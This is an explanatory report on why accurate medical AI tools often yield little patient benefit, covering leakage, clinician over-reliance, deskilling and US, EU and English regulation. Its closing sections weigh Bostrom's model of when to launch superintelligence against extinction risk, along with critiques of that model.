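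The defence works only if readers also understand the number as a ceiling. Becker's Hospital Review's *Top 10 AI applications in healthcare, as ranked by Accenture* told hospital managers that AI "may save" about $150 billion a year by 2026, which sounds more like a forecast. Accenture's own wording supports that reading, because it attached a year to the figure and said it had considered how likely providers were to adopt each use. The UK government's announcement went further and stated that AI "will help to prevent" 22,000 deaths a year. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by publishing the expected result beside the ceiling, with the adoption rate each figure assumes.

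## Why does an accurate system so often bring little benefit?

An accurate tool helps patients only if clinics use it, doctors act on its results, and the treatment works. Suppose 1,000 people in a region have a treatable disease, and the local hospitals introduce a tool to detect it. The tool reaches 60% of them, or 600 people, because some clinics don't have it and some staff don't run it. It flags 80% of those 600, or 480. Half of those alerts, or 240, change a doctor's decision, since doctors ignore some alerts and had already found the disease in other patients. The new treatment helps 20% of the people who receive it, so 48 of the original 1,000 benefit from the tool.

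1,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 48

The maker can truthfully say that its tool finds 80% of the cases it checks, but about 5% of the people with the disease benefit. The table shows how many would benefit if one step improved and the others stayed the same.

| Step | Now | People who gain if the step improves by 10 points | People who gain if the step is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool reaches the patient | 60% | 56 | 80 |
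| It flags the disease | 80% | 54 | 60 |
| The alert changes a decision | 50% | 58 | 96 |
| The treatment helps | 20% | 72 | 240 |

Accuracy has the least room for improvement because it is already high. Treatment has the most, but developing a better drug may take years, while getting more clinics to switch the tool on may take only a few months. The steps also affect one another. A lower alert threshold could let the tool find 90% of cases, but if the extra false alarms lead staff to act on 40% of the true alerts instead of 50%, only 43 people benefit.

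### Test scores that are too high

A tool advertised as finding 80% of cases may find fewer. One common reason is data leakage, in which information the model would not have in ordinary use raises its test score. Researchers may include the same patient's scans in both the training and the test data, or use both sets to fill in missing values. An input may reveal the answer, as antibiotic orders did in Epic's first sepsis model. The people in the test may also differ from those the researchers make claims about.

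Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews that had found leakage, affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list at Princeton University, which has the same title, covered 648 papers in 30 fields. The 2022 paper also examined four papers reporting that complex machine learning predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage that nobody could have found just by reading them, and after correction the complex models did not do substantively better.

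These totals don't show how common leakage is, because they come from fields where someone looked for it. One review of brain imaging found problems in 18 of 122 papers, and one of legal prediction found them in 156 of 171. The totals also depend on judgement. The 2022 total included all 62 papers from Roberts and colleagues' review of COVID-19 imaging models, but the later list counts only 16 of them.

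If the hypothetical tool's true sensitivity were 60% instead of 80%, it would help 36 people instead of 48. Leakage can therefore badly mislead a buyer, but it is only a small part of why about 950 people gain nothing.

### New places and different patients

A test score that is accurate for one hospital can be wrong for another. Suppose some software finds 95% of advanced cases of a disease and 60% of early ones. Its overall sensitivity is 88% in a specialist hospital where 80% of cases are advanced, but 67% in a general practice where only 20% are. A practice that knows its mix of patients could predict this drop if it had separate figures for early and advanced disease. But it would have to test the software to find out how well it works with the practice's own scanner.

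LLMs have a related weakness. The 2026 update of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 100 written cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists. For each case, specialists approved ten changes, such as an extra past illness, that should not have affected the advice. Every model did worse on the altered versions, though scores fell less for clinical tools that search medical literature than for general models. The researchers tracked the worst score across the versions of each case, which tends to fall as versions are added even if a model's answers only vary at random. Some of the decline may therefore come from random variation rather than from the changes themselves.

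### Doctors with AI, and AI alone

Langlotz's lung nodule example assumes that a radiologist perfectly combines the software's findings with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well 227 radiologists combined the two. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients with or without the software's estimates, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The software was more accurate than 78% of them, judged against a panel of five senior specialists. Seeing its estimates did not improve their average accuracy, but seeing the clinical history did.

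The radiologists adjusted their own estimates too little towards the software's. They also treated the software's estimates as independent of their own, although both were based partly on the same X-ray. Suppose the odds of disease are even beforehand, and a shadow on the X-ray leads a radiologist to raise them to 2 to 1. If the software also gives odds of 2 to 1, two independent readings would justify odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the software has only detected the same shadow, the probability should stay close to 67%. Highly certain estimates from the software improved diagnoses, but uncertain ones made them worse. Radiologists could make the same mistakes with a better program than this one, which dates from 2019, because the mistakes are in how they combine evidence.

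Three studies compared doctors using LLMs with the models alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for up to six difficult written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians the same kind of test, but with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with theirs (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025). Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 dermatology doctors with an assistant that cites its sources (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026).

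| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% (90% in the abstract) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 88% (on 192 of the 320 questions) |

The rows use different tests, so results can only be compared within a row. In the first study, the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the physicians had to write their own. Everett and colleagues removed that disadvantage by having clinicians paste in the whole case, and the gap between clinicians using the AI and the AI alone was no longer statistically significant. Their baseline was the clinicians' answers before they saw the AI's, so part of the rise to 82% could come from taking a second look. Clinicians who saw the AI's answer from the start scored 85%.

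Wu and colleagues ran a trial in April 2026 in which 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans with and without GPT-5.4. Access to the AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Some physicians never used the AI, and those who did sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and left out much of its good advice. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and the AI. However, the scoring favoured long answers. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it, so a doctor could lose marks for brevity without putting a patient at risk.

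### Trusting the software too much

Doctors can also follow advice they should reject. In the dermatology study, the assistant led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one, doing so in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought no citation supported it. These numbers are small, and doctors already persuaded by the AI may have judged its citations more favorably. But apparent support also made doctors more likely to accept correct advice, so telling them to distrust citations would lose some of the benefit.

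In ordinary practice, doctors' trust in a system can grow with time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs as an American health system introduced detection software. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully, and the study cannot show which. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none. Patients' death rates were roughly unchanged after the software arrived, but this comparison does not isolate the software's effect.

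### Do doctors lose their skills?

Doctors who rely on software may become worse at working without it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics adopted it. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of 648 later ones. The fall could plausibly have been between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences between the two periods could have contributed.

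A newer Norwegian trial did not find this loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 13 doctors before they had detection software, while they used it and after it was withdrawn. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With AI | After removal |
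|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill by the end. But the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, so the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian doctors also used the software for only about 100 to 300 colonoscopies each, which may be too few to change their habits.

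### Limits outside the software

In the invented region, the system changes the decision for 240 people. If the specialist clinic has room for only 120 of them, 24 people benefit instead of 48. Finding more cases would then only lengthen the queue. A better model could still help by choosing who gets the 120 places. If it picked patients with a 30% chance of benefiting instead of 20%, 36 would benefit. The same limit applies when a hospital has too few nurses to answer alerts or a clinic runs out of drugs.

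The extra abnormalities a system finds may also be harmless. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that colonoscopy software increases the removal of non-precancerous polyps by about 11% to 39%. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

Payment rules can help a useless tool spread or discourage the use of a good one. Medicare's extra payments probably helped the early breast-screening software spread, even though it did not find more cancers. But a clinic paid for each visit loses income if software makes some visits unnecessary.

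The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that even useful technology can take decades to change how people work. Its main example is electricity, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The essay predicts that adoption will be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

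Doctors' use of LLMs partly contradicts that forecast. Wu and colleagues cite a figure of 66% of American physicians using LLMs and call them one of the most rapidly adopted tools of their kind. But a doctor who occasionally asks a chatbot a question without reorganising their work resembles a factory owner who replaced the steam engine and changed nothing else. The essay is more convincing about how long it takes to reorganise work than about how quickly people start using a new tool.

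### Would better models solve the problem?

Many of the disappointing results come from old models, so they may be a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. Models have improved quickly. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 32% and its later model o3 scored 60%, according to *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025). In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the safest system made potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%. Better models would remove some causes of failure more easily than others.

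| Cause | What a better model could improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Little | Flawed tests, including questions the model has already met in training |
| Changed conditions | Accuracy on unfamiliar patients and images | Missing records and unreadable photographs |
| Ignored advice | Clearer reasons and fewer false alarms | Doctors who don't ask, or who misjudge the evidence |
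| Over-reliance | Fewer wrong answers | Rare errors that doctors no longer expect |
| Loss of skill | Less need for the skill | Trouble when the software is unavailable |
| Too few staff or drugs | Better choice of whom to treat first | The shortage |

The objection is stronger if a new model improves several steps at once. Raising only the invented tool's sensitivity, from 80% to 95%, would increase the number of people who benefit from 48 to 57. If the model were also easy enough to use that it reached 75% of patients, and clear enough that 70% of its alerts changed a decision, about 100 people would benefit, about twice the original number.

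The experiments support both sides. GPT-4 barely helped physicians in the first trial, but clinicians did much better with another version of it after researchers changed how the clinicians and the model worked together, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to design. Physicians still left out good advice when they used GPT-5.4, so a much stronger model did not remove the problem.

None of those experiments involved live care. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult measured patients' health, but it used GPT-4o, so it cannot rule out a larger benefit from a 2026 model. The lung-clot study covers five years of real use, but the software checks for only one condition.

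Hospitals could also let AI decide some cases alone, which would keep doctors from misusing its advice. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most of their X-ray cases were best left to either the radiologist or the software alone, and few to a radiologist using the software. That might work for a narrow task such as reading an X-ray. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding from GPT-4's 92% that it could decide cases alone, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case. In a clinic, someone still has to question and examine the patient to get those facts.

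## How should policy weigh promised benefits against risks?

Regulators and health services often have to decide whether to allow or pay for an AI system before anyone knows how much it will help. Patients may get a useless or harmful product if they accept weak evidence, but may die waiting for a good one if they demand strong evidence. Governments face a similar choice about AI as a whole, except that the promised benefits include the end of most disease and the possible harms include human extinction.

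### Clearance by similarity in the United States

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or make the new device less safe or effective. For scan-reading software, the evidence is usually an accuracy test on existing images.

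Relying on similarity to an older device makes sense when that device has a proven benefit, because repeating a large trial after every small improvement would waste time and money. But if nobody tested whether the older device helped patients, later devices can be judged equivalent to it without anyone finding out whether they help either. That helps explain why only three of 1,357 AI devices had a trial that mainly measured patients' health.

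### Software that needs no review

Some software avoids even this step. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it passes four tests, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or published guidelines.
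3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. The agency dropped that wording in January 2026 (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). It still holds that a single specific answer fails the third test, but it does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests.

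| Purpose | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Infection | Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Radiology | Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |
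| Back pain | Chooses a care pathway for chronic pain | Does the same for acute pain after an injury |

The FDA made the change without first asking for public comment. Its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", Gonzalez and Newberger report. A year earlier, in January 2025, the agency had rejected a petition and defended some of the positions it has now loosened, according to the National Law Review.

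Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls the FDA's recent activity a significant shift and notes that the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA has relaxed its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach.

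Covington's reading fits most of the products discussed so far. Software that reads mammograms or chest X-rays still needs clearance. A sepsis alert probably still counts as a device, because the FDA holds that professionals making urgent decisions have no time to check the software's reasoning. The change matters more for assistants built on LLMs, which read notes and can easily be designed to give one answer. The FDA's examples include software that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the product needs no review, its maker is the first to judge whether the alternatives are that improbable.

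The fourth test could still do some good. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how their software produces its advice, what data it relies on and what validation studies found. If IBM had followed this recommendation with Watson for Oncology, doctors would have learned that a few doctors in New York had trained it, largely on invented patients, but they still would not have learned whether it helped anyone.

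### Europe's certificates and England's early use

The EU is stricter than the US about decision-support software. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. A program that recommends an antibiotic, which the FDA would now leave unregulated, would usually need such a certificate. The maker must also supply a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after launch.

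However, a clinical evaluation can rely largely on accuracy studies, and the EU gave older products extra years to comply. The survey of European radiology products showed that stricter rules have not produced much public evidence of benefit either.

England has tried a compromise. Since 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service, has carried out early value assessments of promising products. NICE can recommend that hospitals use a product for a limited time while the maker collects specified evidence, after which NICE reviews its decision.

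The compromise works only if enough hospitals go without the product to allow a comparison. In the English stroke project, most comparison hospitals adopted stroke AI on their own, which made its effect harder to measure. NICE must also be willing to reject the product later, when staff may depend on it.

### The case for speed and the case for proof

Delay can lead to deaths. If the Saudi sepsis trial's estimate is correct and its alert prevented one death for every 206 admissions, a hospital group with 100,000 admissions a year would have about 1,450 preventable deaths while it waited three years for a second trial. People who demand more proof seldom count these deaths, partly because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived.

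The argument for requiring proof of benefit before adoption is that most hospitals are slow to withdraw a disappointing product. American clinics kept using early breast-screening software for years after the first large study found no clear gain in detection, spending money that could have paid for something that worked.

An invented example shows how the two arguments combine. A tool has a 30% chance of saving 500 lives a year, a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of causing 200 deaths a year. The expected gain is 130 lives a year (0.3 × 500 − 0.1 × 200). A two-year trial would show which of these effects the tool has. The table shows the expected number of lives saved over ten years, first if the tool is free and then if the money spent on it could save 200 lives a year elsewhere.

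| Policy | Free tool | Costly tool |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere and never test | 1,300 | −700 |
| Run a small trial for two years, then adopt if it works | 1,200 | 720 |
| Give it to a random half of hospitals for two years, then adopt if it works | 1,330 | 650 |

Supporters of speed are right that adopting a free tool immediately is better than waiting for a small trial. But a randomised rollout is better still, because half of the hospitals benefit immediately and everyone learns whether the tool works. If the tool is expensive, adopting it without a test is by far the worst choice. A small trial would often miss a modest benefit, which is another reason to randomise the rollout. The Saudi sepsis trial used a similar design.

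### Bostrom's argument about superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risk of human extinction, applies the same reasoning on a much larger scale, to the question of when humanity should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, because around 170,000 people already die every day. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player risks death for nothing.

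Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live in the future. He leaves an analysis from that view for later work and says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. A launch either kills everyone at once or succeeds, and people then live much longer. Launching raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below this level:

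acceptable risk = 1 − (expected remaining years without the technology ÷ expected remaining years with it).

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). The highest acceptable risk of failure is then 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

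That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. If life also improved so that each year after the launch were worth two of today's, the acceptable risk would rise to 67%.

### What if the cures do not arrive?

In Bostrom's model, the cures are certain to arrive if humanity survives. Suppose instead that they arrive with probability *c*, and that people otherwise live their usual 40 years. If *L* is life expectancy with the cures,

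acceptable risk = 1 − 40 ÷ [*c* × *L* + (1 − *c*) × 40].

| Chance that the cures arrive | Acceptable risk if *L* is 1,400 years | Acceptable risk if *L* is 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 94.4% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 77.3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 25.4% | 0.5% |

Doubt about the cures makes a large difference when the promised benefit is modest, but much less when it is 1,400 years of life. The chance that the cures arrive would have to fall to about one in 300 before the acceptable risk dropped below 10%. Anyone who accepts the rest of the model therefore cannot reject its conclusion just because AI companies have made exaggerated promises.

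The table also works if *c* is the share of people who receive the cures, because the formula depends only on the average. A reader of Bostrom's paper on the online forum LessWrong raised the possibility that only about 3,000 billionaires would get them. In a world of eight billion people, the acceptable risk would then be about 0.001%.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Humanity can also wait and make the technology safer, so Bostrom's later models ask how long to wait. The best date balances two dangers. While people wait, some die of ordinary causes and miss the cures, but safety research makes a launch less likely to kill everyone. Rearranging his formula for the best date shows that people should wait until the risk falls to

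(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1 ÷ 40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 ÷ 1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and in the model the launch should wait until the risk falls to 18.6%. At that point, another year's work would cut the risk of extinction by about two percentage points, but waiting for it would lower people's chance of reaching the cures by about as much. If safety work halved the risk every year, the launch should wait until the risk was 3.4%. If it removed only 1% a year, the launch should go ahead at a risk of 69%, because waiting would reduce the risk so slowly.

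Bostrom then changes what counts as a benefit. The table shows how long it is best to wait if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each row adds another change to those above it.

| Assumption | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
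| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom argues that safety research may speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. He assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build such a system quickly and then pause for anything from a few months to a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

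He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. It might drive research underground or into military programmes. Companies might also keep improving chips and algorithms, so that progress would be more explosive when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

### Objections about consent and future people

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, accepts that superintelligence could greatly extend life, but objects to almost everything else in Bostrom's argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom ignores future generations, although many people now alive care about them. He also thinks ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

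Bostrom replied to similar complaints on LessWrong that the person-affecting view deserves some weight but is not his final view, and that someone can analyse a patient's options without taking the decision away from the patient. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's demand. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could refuse the launch of superintelligence. A higher average life expectancy does not give a company the right to impose the risk on everyone else.

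Concern for future people can also make the best wait much longer. One reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, falling by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. By the paper's formula, the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, so the sacrifice looks small.

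How much people care about the distant future is harder to establish. Bostrom argued that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future ones. A critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and much further ahead for nuclear waste. The critic added that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. This distinction matters because the main models in Bostrom's paper give humanity's survival no value beyond the lives of people who already exist.

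Another reader pointed out that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would think it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The gamble seems even worse, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance.

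### Other routes to a longer life

Superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Several readers suggested research on ageing or cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify waiting longer to build superintelligence, but he noted that few people choose cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow.

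In one scenario in his paper, deaths from other causes fall to the same low level before any launch. The best pause then becomes longer, but not dramatically longer unless people value the future nearly as much as the present. In another example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly wait 50 years for a much safer launch.

A critic objected that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a good objection because, without that estimate, his main results apply only if superintelligence is the only realistic hope of a very long life. If narrower AI could deliver part of the benefit, there would be less reason to accept a large risk.

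### Do people demand the same evidence for benefits and risks?

Bostrom tries starting risks from 1% to 99%, but in most of his models a successful launch of superintelligence always brings the same 1,400 years of life. On LessWrong, he described that figure as somewhat arbitrary and chosen to illustrate the point. He also considers it cautious, since superintelligence might extend life much further. Even so, he treats the risk as uncertain and the benefit as known, though nobody has direct evidence about either.

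Dario Amodei is a clearer example of uneven standards. In a passage Häggström quotes, he criticises theoretical predictions of disaster and warns of "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". That warning also applies to his own prediction of extremely fast medical progress. Häggström is uneven in the opposite direction when he presses Amodei for concrete reasons to doubt the danger, but he also calls the prospects for life extension "excellent" without asking for evidence.

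Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments will neglect some risks if they require strong evidence before they regulate. They compared this requirement to the demands for evidence that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation. In their view, the first rules should help governments find evidence. Other proposals would put the burden of proof on the developers who promise the benefits, by making them pass an independent audit before they build a powerful system.

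Policy cannot reasonably require conclusive proof of either danger or safety. No trial can test the risk of human extinction, so a government that waited for proof would never act on it. Requiring proof that an unbuilt system is safe could block it forever. A better standard would depend on the consequences of a wrong decision. Modest evidence may be enough for a hospital to try a program that it can switch off if the results disappoint. Because a catastrophe cannot be reversed, a government has reason to act on weaker evidence of danger and to demand stronger evidence of safety.

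### Do narrow tools support the case for general AI?

Software that finds breast cancer shows that AI can help patients, but it is a poor argument for hurrying towards superintelligence. Sweden could keep its mammography software even if every company stopped developing more powerful models. A reader of Bostrom's paper made a similar point when he objected to treating superintelligence and no progress at all as the only options. Assistants such as AI Consult are harder to separate from the development of more powerful models because they run on general models, but halting that development would not take the existing models away.

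The failures of narrow tools such as Watson are also weak evidence about what a far more capable system could discover. They are better evidence about delivery, since a cure has to go through trials, factories and clinics however it is discovered. Bostrom thinks AI just short of general intelligence is unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because many new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach people around the world. In his model, however, the death rate falls as soon as a more capable system is successfully launched.

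Adding a delay to the simple model changes the acceptable risk very little. If the cures took 20 years to reach people, about 39% of those now alive would die before then at current death rates, but the acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 95%. The promised 1,400 years of life outweigh almost any realistic allowance for delay, as they do for the chance that the cures never arrive. The record of medical AI therefore matters most in arguments about benefits of ordinary size, such as a promise that the next generation of models will cut cancer deaths by a tenth.

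### Practical rules

A policymaker can start by discounting untested claims and checking whether the decision changes. If a tool would still be worth buying with a tenth of its promised benefit, a health service can reasonably buy it and measure the results. If it is worth buying only if the full benefit appears, the service should wait for a trial. In Bostrom's simple model, the acceptable risk stays very high under the same discount, falling from 97% to 77% when either the chance of the cures or the extra years of life is cut to a tenth.

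Health services can also make payment depend on evidence. Medicare pays for some treatments only if patients take part in an approved study. Germany lets insurers pay for health apps during a trial period while the makers collect evidence. Either approach might have limited the spread of early breast-screening software.

Basing each hospital's payment on its own results would be less sensible. At the rates in the Swedish screening trial, a clinic that screened 10,000 women would expect about 18 interval cancers without AI and 16 with it. Chance could easily produce a larger difference, so the payment would mostly reflect luck. A fairer contract would base the price on the combined results of many clinics, ideally with some randomly chosen to start using AI later.

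Approval can also come in stages, with expansion allowed only after good results. Bostrom similarly recommends that the launch date for superintelligence depend on safety tests rather than be fixed in advance. He notes that the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on them. The tests could also give false comfort. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes any single test 80% of the time, so a government that relied on one good result would often approve a very dangerous system.
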